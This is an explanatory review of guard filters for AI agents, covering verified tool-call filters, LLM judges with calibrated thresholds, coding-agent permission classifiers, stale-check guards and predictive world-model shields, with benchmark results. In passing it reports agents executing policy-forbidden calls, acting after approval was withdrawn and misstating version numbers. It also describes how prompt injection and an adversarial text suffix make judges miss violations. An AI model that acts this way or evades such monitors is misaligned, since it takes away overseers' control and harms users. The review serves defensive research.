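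The proof shows that the program's decision always matches the formal meaning of the policy. This rules out bugs in the filter's logic, such as mishandling nested conditions about time. The computer checks the proof once, when it builds the policy, so nothing needs to be proved while the agent works.

The proof takes the policy and the facts as given. A language model helped draft the rules from written company policies and people corrected them, but the rules may still be incomplete or wrong. The proof also assumes that the software reading the databases reports their contents accurately and that every consequential call passes through the filter. It doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a separate model simulated the screen on which customers confirm an action, and it made mistakes, such as omitting the customer's payment limit from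 one approval. LEANGUARD then correctly applied its rules to wrong information, as the water tank's shield did with the faulty gauge.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Each model attempted 278 tasks. Without the filter, the agents executed at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the filter, they executed none. Of the forbidden calls, 17 skipped a required earlier step, 14 didn't fit the current state of the record, and 3 broke an outright prohibition (one call fits two categories).

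Sankar and colleagues point out that the result had to be zero, because the filter's own rules define what counts as forbidden. The 33 is a minimum, since nobody could check afterwards whether the customers had consented. For a less circular measure, a language model compared the executed calls with the companies' full written policies. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without the filter and 5.6% to 6.5% with it, depending on what the agent was told after a block. An audit of the flagged runs found errors by the judging model, but also real gaps. For example, the Lean policy didn't limit how much extra mobile data a customer could buy in total.

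The second benchmark, DTap, contains attacks on agents in areas such as travel, finance and law. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks, which are placed in the agent's own instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data in these tests, so their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes to data. Success on ordinary telecom tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The filter allowed no call that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a wrong bill amount, and a tool-call filter doesn't check replies.

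LEANGUARD stopped 24,461 calls during attacks, excluding the medical tasks, where a separate problem with patient registration distorted the results. For 13% of these calls, it couldn't determine what the tool would do. Across all areas, and with ordinary tasks included, there were 5,792 such calls. Almost half were general shell commands, which can delete a file, send data or start another program, so a short description can't cover their effects. Another 835 were stock orders without a price, whose cost the filter couldn't calculate. The shield for the water tank allowed any action whose outcome its designer had forgotten to enter, whereas LEANGUARD blocks such actions, so gaps in its model lead to false blocks instead of misses.

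### When blocking raises task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that rules made agents more successful on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, even though a blocked agent has fewer options. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed command, including ones that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, the agent left the database in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

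They added four checks, written as ordinary code, that read the database before the agent changes it. The success rate of the small model GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment. The checks help because an agent can still do something else after a blocked cancellation, whereas carrying out a forbidden one makes the task fail permanently. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation. The agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks and in at most 1 of 16 without them, because the cancellation check uses the booking record rather than the customer's story.

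The checks varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, while the baggage check blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. The baggage check always gives the same result for the same input, but its rule is mostly wrong. When Reddy and colleagues removed checks one at a time from a larger set of five, only removing the cancellation check lowered the success rate.

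Their checks did not improve results in the shop, where the tools themselves reject forbidden orders. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. This difference could be chance, though a coding error in one check also blocked some valid second attempts.

Other results fit this pattern only partly. With FORGE, the average success of three leading models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. Nearly all of the airline gain came from the 33 of 150 task-model pairs in which FORGE blocked something. But LEANGUARD lowered overall success from 72.7% to 68.9% when it gave no reason for a block, and to 70.9% when it did. Most of the loss was on the shop tasks. Rules probably help most where a tool would otherwise accept a violation without an error and the database alone is enough to detect it.

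### Asking a model to judge

Fixed rules can't decide every case, so many filters use a language model as a judge. Ray tested 23 such judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' goals. Each judge rated how likely the action was to violate a policy. The usual measure of such ratings is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless action. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and larger models were not consistently better.

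The judges saw the instructions without the surrounding conversation or tool outputs, so the test doesn't show how well they would rate real tool calls. On a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.98. Detection also depends on the kind of violation. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in the hand-made set but only 54% of AgentDojo's attack goals, with about 10% false blocks on each.

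A judge can also lack the information it needs. Ray took 123 tool calls and presented each one twice, once as the user's request and once as an unauthorised instruction from a tool's output. The call was identical in both versions, so a judge that reads only the call can do no better than chance. When Ray also told the judges where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher score in almost all pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did only slightly better than chance, and a half-billion-parameter model did no better than chance.

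### Choosing a threshold

The filter blocks every action that scores at or above a threshold, which the designer has to choose. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration, in which the judge scores n known violations. If the tolerated miss rate is τ, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)τ rounded down.

If the next violation comes from the same source as the n examples, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The probability that it falls below the k-th lowest example score is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than τ. This bound holds for any judge, but with a bad judge, the threshold has to be so low that the filter also blocks many harmless actions.

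Ray used half of the 35 attack goals for calibration, about 17 at a time. For a tolerated miss rate of 5%, k is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so no threshold is usable and the filter has to block everything. For 10%, k is 1, and the threshold is the lowest score of any known violation. With Gemma-2-9B as the judge, this threshold produced about 1% misses and 78% false blocks. The small sample explains part of the false blocks, because it made the threshold much stricter than the 10% target required. At a target of 20%, the judge missed about 14% of the violations, with an uncertainty range that extended up to 26%.

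Long tasks need even more examples. To keep the risk over 20 steps below 10%, Ray's basic method allows a miss rate of 0.5% per step, and k reaches 1 only with at least 199 known violations. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this requirement, but those tasks must come from the same source as the tasks the filter is later used on.

That condition is the weak point of the method. If a company calibrates its filter on last year's incidents and then gives the agent a new tool or a new kind of user, the proof no longer applies to the miss rate. The filter can cause such a change itself, because an agent whose actions are blocked may propose different ones.

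Attackers change the cases on purpose. Ray added a short, fixed piece of text to what the judges read, without changing the underlying action. With the threshold unchanged, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. If an attacker can raise the miss rate per step by at most η, the risk over H steps is at most δ + Hη, where δ is the risk the designer calibrated for. With a calibrated risk of 10% and an η of 20 percentage points, a single step carries a risk of up to 30%. The designer could compensate for η by calibrating more strictly, but if η is larger than the tolerated risk per step, this method again blocks everything. The attack doesn't affect the payment limit or the revocation rule, because they don't depend on the judge's reading of the text.

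### Permission classifiers in coding agents

Developers now use such judges at scale mainly in coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user before it ran most commands. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing files within the project. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier.

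The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not read the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve a call, or the tools' outputs, which may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, it can't check where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

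It uses a fast filter to flag suspicious actions, then a slower second stage that reasons about them and releases those it classifies as harmless. The table shows the effect of the second stage.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
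| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is uncertain because it is based on only 52 actions, and its 95% interval is roughly 8% to 30%. Anthropic found that in the misses, the classifier usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

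*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the system independently and got a much worse result, using tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the scope or risk of the action is not. The system missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%, and blocked about 20% of the safe ones, according to besthub.dev's summary of the paper, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Some of the misses were file edits, which never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The 81% is not an estimate for everyday use, because the tasks targeted the question of consent that Anthropic had named as the weak point, and another Claude model labelled most of the actions, with some human checking. Still, the gap between 17% and 81% shows that a miss rate measured on one set of cases is a poor guide to the rate on another.

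For everyday use, it is better to compare the classifier with the person who would otherwise click "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But ordinary users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that many of them barely read the requests.

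Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 72 attack scenarios. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded when it had full access and 5.8% succeeded with Codex's automatic review. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so Claude's result is due more to the models' own resistance than to the filter. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review.

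Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier directly with artificial cases. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more facts. Its input now includes whether an upload's destination is public or private, because the same upload can be routine to a private destination and a leak to a public one. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier also receives the current status of the code repository, which shows what the command would destroy.

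## Tool-call filters that check outdated facts

If another program edits a file while Claude Code's classifier is evaluating a command, the repository status that the classifier received is out of date by the time the command runs. Any filter that checks a fact before a tool acts on it has this check-to-use gap, and security researchers call the resulting flaw "time of check to time of use". A better sensor would not prevent this state error, because the reading was correct when the filter took it.

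The problem is older than AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how an outdated check caused an outage of Amazon's cloud database DynamoDB in October 2025. Several copies of a program maintain the network addresses customers use to reach the database. Each copy checks once that its plan of addresses is newer than the one in use, then applies it. One copy ran unusually slowly, and by the time it reached the database's main address, another copy had installed a much newer plan there. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. A clean-up routine then deleted the old plan, leaving the main address pointing nowhere. Customers in the affected region had trouble connecting for almost three hours.

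### Three guards for one snapshot

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied what a filter should check at the last moment. In one example, an agent wants to promote a snapshot, meaning to make a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent reads the snapshot's database record. The snapshot has passed validation and has not been promoted yet, and policy permits the promotion. The record's version number, which increases with every change, is 17.

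Before the agent's write arrives, a new validation could fail, which would make promotion unsafe and raise the version from 17 to 18. A harmless update to an audit field would also raise it to 18. If a monitoring program added a note in another table, the version would stay at 17.

Zheng and colleagues compare three guards, which are checks the database performs as part of the write. A global guard blocks the write if anything at all has changed since the agent read the record. A version guard blocks it if that record's version number has changed. A condition guard ignores version numbers and rechecks the safety condition, which requires the snapshot to be valid, intact, permitted and not yet promoted.

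| Change before the write | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Audit field changes, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Monitoring note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction with an agent that proposes an £80 refund under a £100 limit. If somebody lowers the limit to £90, the version changes but the refund is still allowed, whereas a new limit of £50 would rule it out. Their system stores the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks only the conditions that a change could affect.

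### What the guards blocked

ShiftGuard, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting somebody a role. Three small open models produced 3,456 proposals. The team replayed the same proposals under every guard, so differences between the guards can't come from the models behaving differently. They also built the operations on the PostgreSQL database.

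In the main database test, a script proposed the correct action, and a second program usually made a change between the guard's check and the action's execution. Each guard made 3,520 decisions. The change made the action unsafe in 1,600 of them and was harmless in another 1,600. Nothing changed in the remaining 320.

| Method | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes, as a share of all decisions |
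|---|---|---|
| Check first, write later | 0% | 45.5% |
| Global guard | 100% | 0% |
| Version guard | 80% | 0% |
| Condition guard | 0% | 0% |

The 80% false-block rate reflects the test's design, in which 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes affected the record itself. A system with fewer such changes would have fewer false blocks. The 45.5% also reflects the design, and it means that checking first missed all 1,600 unsafe changes and so did no better than writing without a check.

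In a second test, where the changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a check led to an unsafe write, compared with up to 66% of attempts without one. The check ran a fraction of a millisecond before the write, so changes rarely happened in between. A last-moment check therefore prevents most accidents, but it gives less protection against an attacker who can time a change. Checking also gives less protection if the filter then waits an hour for a person to approve the action.

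False blocks reduced how often agents safely completed their attempts in a busy system. When sixteen programs were making changes and 70% of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts under the condition guard, 33.5% under the version guard and 3.5% under the global guard. A condition guard can also report which condition failed, and models that received this information retried unsafe writes less often.

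None of the guards covers what happens after the write. If validation fails a millisecond after the promotion, the bad snapshot is already official.

### Where the version number comes from

A version guard needs the number of the version the agent read. The software that runs the agent can record this number when it reads the database, or the agent can include it in its proposal. The second method is riskier because the agent may give the wrong number. Suppose the agent reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If validation then fails, the record moves to version 18, the numbers match, and the guard allows the promotion.

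When Zheng and colleagues replayed the 3,456 proposals, version numbers supplied by the agent led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, while numbers recorded by the runtime led to none. Phi-4-mini accounted for all of the unsafe writes. It misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. Larger models copied the number more reliably, but a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters still had a rate of 1.1%. Since the runtime handles the read anyway, there is little reason to rely on the agent for this number.

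### Facts that the condition leaves out

The condition guard's perfect result covers only changes that its condition mentions. Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that it does not mention:

- somebody has promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset,
- the approval for granting a role has expired,
- another replacement of the same password or key is already under way,
- a new job has started to use the file that the agent wants to delete, and
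- the quota for additional workers has run out.

The condition guard let all five through in every trial. It read fresh data each time, but its condition omitted the relevant fact, a specification error that fresher data cannot fix.

The global and version guards stopped the first three hazards because those changes raised the record's version number. They missed the other two because the database stored those changes in separate tables that neither guard tracked. The version guard is crude, but it can catch a change to the record that nobody thought to include in a condition. For an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a file, catching such changes may be worth some extra false blocks.

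A condition can also include the right fact but read it from the wrong source. When the condition guard read the policy from a cached copy, it missed every policy change, just as it did when the condition left out the policy. To measure the effect of such omissions, Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted links between actions and the one fact that made each action unsafe. With 10% of the links missing, their system allowed 9.97% of the unsafe actions.

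### Narrowing the gap

Many tools don't let a filter attach a condition to a write. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested what an agent's developers can do then. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. They labelled 56 of these tasks as potentially vulnerable because a later call depends on data from an earlier call still being current.

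The first of three tested defences rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second is a monitor that stops pairs of tool calls that GPT-4o had identified as risky from the tools' descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. The third fuses two calls into one so that the agent doesn't reason between them, which shortened the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

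With all three defences, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, but it probably includes only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. If so, most vulnerable runs don't appear in either figure. Fusing the calls looks like the most useful defence, but a change can still happen within 0.07 seconds unless the service behind the tools checks and writes in one step.

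Agents that use a web browser have the same problem, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work that found this flaw exploitable in ten open-source browser agents. Just before each action, the defence in *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) compares the page with its earlier state. If a relevant part has changed, it pauses the agent and notifies the user.

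### What a database can check during a write

A check and a write are atomic if nothing else can happen between them. Databases can make them atomic for some conditions. According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, if another program is already changing a row, an update to that row waits for the change to finish, then tests its condition again on the new version. This protects the snapshot promotion because the validation result is in the row that the agent wants to change.

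In PostgreSQL's default mode, however, a command does not see changes that other programs make to other rows while it runs. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a condition to the file deletion that no job may be using the file, with such uses stored in a separate table. The condition worked if the other job had already registered its use. If the job was registering its use while the deletion ran, the agent deleted the file in all 100 trials.

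The fix was to have both programs lock the file's row before doing anything else. With the lock, no unsafe deletions occurred in 100 trials, and each deletion took about 0.2 milliseconds longer. The lock protects the file only if every program that registers a use of it also takes the lock.

PostgreSQL also has a "serializable" mode, which guarantees that transactions have the same effect as if they had run one after another. It cancels transactions that would break this guarantee, and the software has to retry them. In ShiftGuard's main test, this mode produced no unsafe writes and no false blocks, but it took a median of 0.68 milliseconds, compared with 0.19 for the condition guard.

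The version number of a single record is often not enough to detect a conflict, for example when agents share a budget. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. Two agents each transfer 1 credit from different accounts at the same time. Both transfers pass the check, and the team's spending reaches 11. The agents change different account records, so neither account's version number reveals the conflict. In a test with 256 transfers and room for 50, about 80 went through when the software checked the budget without locking it. Exactly 50 went through when it locked the budget from the check until the write. Ray's payment filter would make the same mistake if two copies of it read a recipient's running total at the same time.

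An agent can also pass on outdated information without writing anything. In a scenario from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent reads a support ticket and hands the task on, while another agent updates the ticket. A database that validates only writes would not catch this. Locking the ticket before the first agent reads it prevents the error, but other agents may then have to drop their work.

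### Conditions held in another service

A database cannot lock a fact that another service controls. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares to deploy a program. The owner then withdraws approval in a separate service. The program hasn't changed, so a version check passes and the deployment goes ahead.

He tested several defences with separate approval and ticket services. The results were the same in all 15 runs of each case.

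| Defence | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn between check and write |
|---|---|---|
| Version check on the ticket | Allows | Allows |
| Asking both services again | Blocks | Allows |
| Single-use reservation | Blocks | Blocks |

With the reservation, the approval service issues a pass for one exact action, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write. If the approval is already gone, the approval service doesn't issue a pass. But if the owner withdraws approval after that, the pass remains valid until it expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but cause more legitimate writes to arrive after their passes have expired. On cloud machines handling requests from sixteen agents at once, about 96% of writes to separate targets arrived within 0.1 seconds and nearly all within 0.3 seconds.

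Deployed products have had this problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, the product kept relying on an approval after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval didn't cover.

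A filter can't rely on the agent to notice such changes. In 36 test runs with each model, Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval or changed another relevant fact without notifying the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When he notified the agents immediately, the numbers fell to one and zero, respectively. But a notice doesn't help if the change comes after the agent has sent its last command.

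Reservations can also protect an action while it waits for human approval. If the software rechecks the budget only after the reviewer answers, another agent may have already spent the money, making the approval useless. Peng and Wu's system can set the money aside when the request goes to the reviewer, while unrelated payments continue.

Many outside services, such as banks and email providers, cannot take part in a database transaction. For these, Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money, sending the payment with an identifier that prevents a retry from paying twice, and then updating the budget according to the result. They have not built this part yet. If the bank's reply never arrives, the filter can't determine whether the payment went through, so the money has to stay reserved until somebody finds out.

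## Filters that predict consequences with a learned model

Even a filter with fully up-to-date facts can miss later harm, because an action that is harmless in itself can leave the agent with no safe way to continue. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues give a shopping assistant a cart with seven items worth $469.89 and a budget of $50. The assistant can remove five items before checkout. In one run, a Llama model first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a filter that looked at one step at a time would have approved all three. But the cart then held items at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, with two removals left. Removing the two most expensive would still leave $50.99, so the third removal had made it impossible to stay within the budget. The final bill was $118.98.

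A shield finds such steps by working backwards through a model that an engineer wrote. Nobody can write a complete model of a web browser or a phone, so some filters use a model trained on data, or prompt a language model, to predict what will happen.

### Predict, score, then allow or revise

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is setting up a Python project and proposes to change the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project would then run, so a filter that considers only the current step would probably allow the change. But system programs depend on the old version, and repairing the damage may mean reinstalling the operating system.

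Before each action, SafePred gives a language model the task, the contents of the screen, the proposed action, the most recent steps, the agent's plan and a list of safety policies. The model predicts in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the task later, for example by causing something irreversible. It then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score. If the score doesn't exceed a threshold, the agent may act. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and proposes another action, which goes through the same check. The model makes a single overall judgement of the long-term effects instead of simulating every later step, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable.

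Machine-learning researchers call such a predictor a "world model". The filter also needs policies that define a bad outcome, which the predictor doesn't include and somebody has to supply. A learned predictor is hard for an engineer to inspect, like the learned scores in Sue and colleagues' filter.

### Imagined futures in games and robotics

The approach comes from reinforcement learning. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced "latent shielding", in which an agent learns to summarize each situation in a compact numerical form and to predict how its actions change that summary. The agent also learns which summaries correspond to unsafe states. Before each action, the shield simulates several continuations and replaces the action if too many of them contain a violation.

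They tested it in a grid world with unsafe squares, where the shield predicted 20 possible continuations of two steps each. When the layout stayed the same, the trained agent entered an unsafe square 0.3 times per episode with the shield and 2.25 times without it. A shield that looked ahead in the actual simulator instead of a learned model had no violations. They acknowledge that their method gives up the formal guarantee and that its safety depends on how accurately the model captures the environment's dynamics. The model also has to be trained on examples of unsafe states, so the agent has to enter them during training. When the layout varied, the shielded agent entered unsafe states 14,018 times during training, only slightly fewer than the unshielded agent's 15,309.

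Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, work out how accurate the learned model must be. Suppose the shield predicts n steps ahead and its risk estimate may be off by at most ε. Their theorem requires that, in every state, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true and modelled next-state distributions is at most ε²/(2n²). By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between them is then at most ε/(2n). Over n steps these errors add up to at most ε/2, leaving the other ε/2 for sampling error.

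For a look-ahead of 20 steps and an ε of 0.1, the model's error, measured as total variation, must not exceed 0.0025 in any state, and the shield needs about 740 simulated futures for 95% confidence. Doubling the look-ahead halves the permitted error. Goodall and Belardinelli call this accuracy assumption "quite strong" and say it may hold only once the agent has sufficiently explored the whole environment, though accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. When the shield intervenes, it hands control to a backup policy, which the agent also has to learn.

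In a simulated task where a robot had to reach goals and avoid hazards, their best shielded variant committed 9,354 violations in a million frames of training. An agent with the same kind of learned model, but with penalties for violations instead of a shield, committed 24,996. Current work on driving has the same dependence on a learned model. *SAFER* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the outcomes of several candidate manoeuvres and maps where it expects collisions, and states that this map is only as reliable as the network that predicts the risk.

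### Results on computers and phones

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent on OS-Harm, which consists of desktop tasks, and WASP, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages. They compared it with HarmonyGuard, a filter that checks each step against the policies without predicting its consequences.

| Benchmark | Filter | Runs that complied with policy | Tasks completed |
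|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | None | 87% | 22% |
| OS-Harm | HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% |
| OS-Harm | SafePred | 99% | 35% |
| WASP | None | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| WASP | HarmonyGuard | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| WASP | SafePred | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are large gains, but most of them concern immediate risks. Chen and colleagues classify every attack in WASP as immediate, and only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks as carrying a delayed risk. In those 44, the agent complied with the policies 41 times without a filter and 44 times with SafePred, so the evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm comes from three tasks. Compliance fell back to 41 when Chen and colleagues removed the long-term prediction. The agent completed 11 of the 44 tasks with SafePred and 10 without a filter. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks, and 24 of the 35 completed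 tasks were among the other 56. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also achieved full compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied SafePred to agent runs from four other benchmarks and got much weaker results. SafePred flagged between 15% and 38% of the unsafe runs, and falsely flagged between 1% and 44% of the safe ones. They were promoting a competing filter. Their test also didn't measure how well SafePred helps an agent find a safer action, but a filter can't prevent harm that it doesn't flag.

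DreamGuard works more like latent shielding. It updates a numerical summary of the run and predicts the next summary without generating text. A check takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred. On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard flagged 96% of the unsafe runs and 4% of the safe ones. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it flagged 77% of the unsafe runs and 29% of the safe ones. Ray's conformal thresholds can also be less reliable on data unlike the data used to set them.

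*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for phone agents, which can buy something or delete data with a single tap. The filter first screens the user's instruction. Then, before each action, a model with 8 billion parameters describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task. Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 150 risky and 100 harmless tasks. They report weighted averages of several rates, from which the individual rates can be calculated.

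| Agent | Risky tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37%, 13% | 92%, 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46%, 16% | 93%, 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43%, 13% | 42%, 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two-thirds of the risky completions, but the two stronger agents also lost more than a quarter of the harmless tasks they could otherwise complete. Its model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and about 50% for guessing. The model's special training explains only a small part of the gain. The Qwen agent's combined safety and usefulness score rose from 0.191 to 0.596 with SeerGuard, and to 0.554 when the ordinary Qwen model did the checking in the same set-up.

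### When refusing is dangerous

A phone usually waits when a filter ends a task, but a car that approaches an obstacle at 10 metres per second does not. Pandya and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, therefore train a monitor and a fallback policy together. They start from a margin ℓ, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative after a failure. The value of an action is the smallest margin the system will reach if it takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. Leaving out chance, this gives

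Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) },

where z is the agent's information about the situation, a is the action, and s′ and z′ are the next state and the next information. If Q is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest Q. A shield's backward calculation serves the same purpose, but here a small language model learns Q by trial and error in a simulator, from text descriptions of the scene.

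In simulated driving, this fallback policy reached the goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a policy that had the exact positions. The monitor was less reliable and detected only 56% of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. It had learned to overestimate the fallback's ability to recover, which is a dynamics error about the filter itself.

Training the monitor and the recovery policy together improves the timing of interventions. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise only actions that cause a crash in the next step. Combining it with a separately trained recovery policy hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor often intervened too late to steer away. In the shopping task, their filter kept 7 of 8 carts within the budget, compared with 5 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 7 for GPT-4o without special training. The method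 needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many software tasks lack, and each filter covers one fixed safety rule.

### Optional and enforced predictions

Most of these results come from comparing whole systems, so a gain could come from the predictions or from something else the filter does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tried to separate the steps between a prediction and a safer action. They compared agents without a predictor, agents that could consult one but ignore it, and agents whose actions had to pass the predictor's check. In the third setup, the filter returned blocked actions to the agent for revision and checked the revised versions. Four models were tested as agents, and each served as its own predictor.

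One of the two benchmarks, HarnessAudit, contains digital workflows with limits on which tools, data and recipients an agent may use. The table shows its scores for safety and task completion, both out of 100.

| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
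| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Enforcement made all four agents safer here but sometimes reduced completion. For GPT-5.6-Terra, safety rose by 5.78 points and completion fell by 4.66. The optional predictor made two of the agents less safe. Agents consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20%, and it was zero for GPT-5.6-Terra.

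On the second benchmark, IS-Bench, which simulates household tasks, enforcement clearly helped only one agent. Gemini's share of tasks completed with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, while GLM's fell from 28.3% to 21.2% and the other two agents' fell slightly. Small differences on this benchmark mean little. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional predictor in these tasks, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower with the predictor available than without it. That drop came from either chance or the presence of an unused tool.

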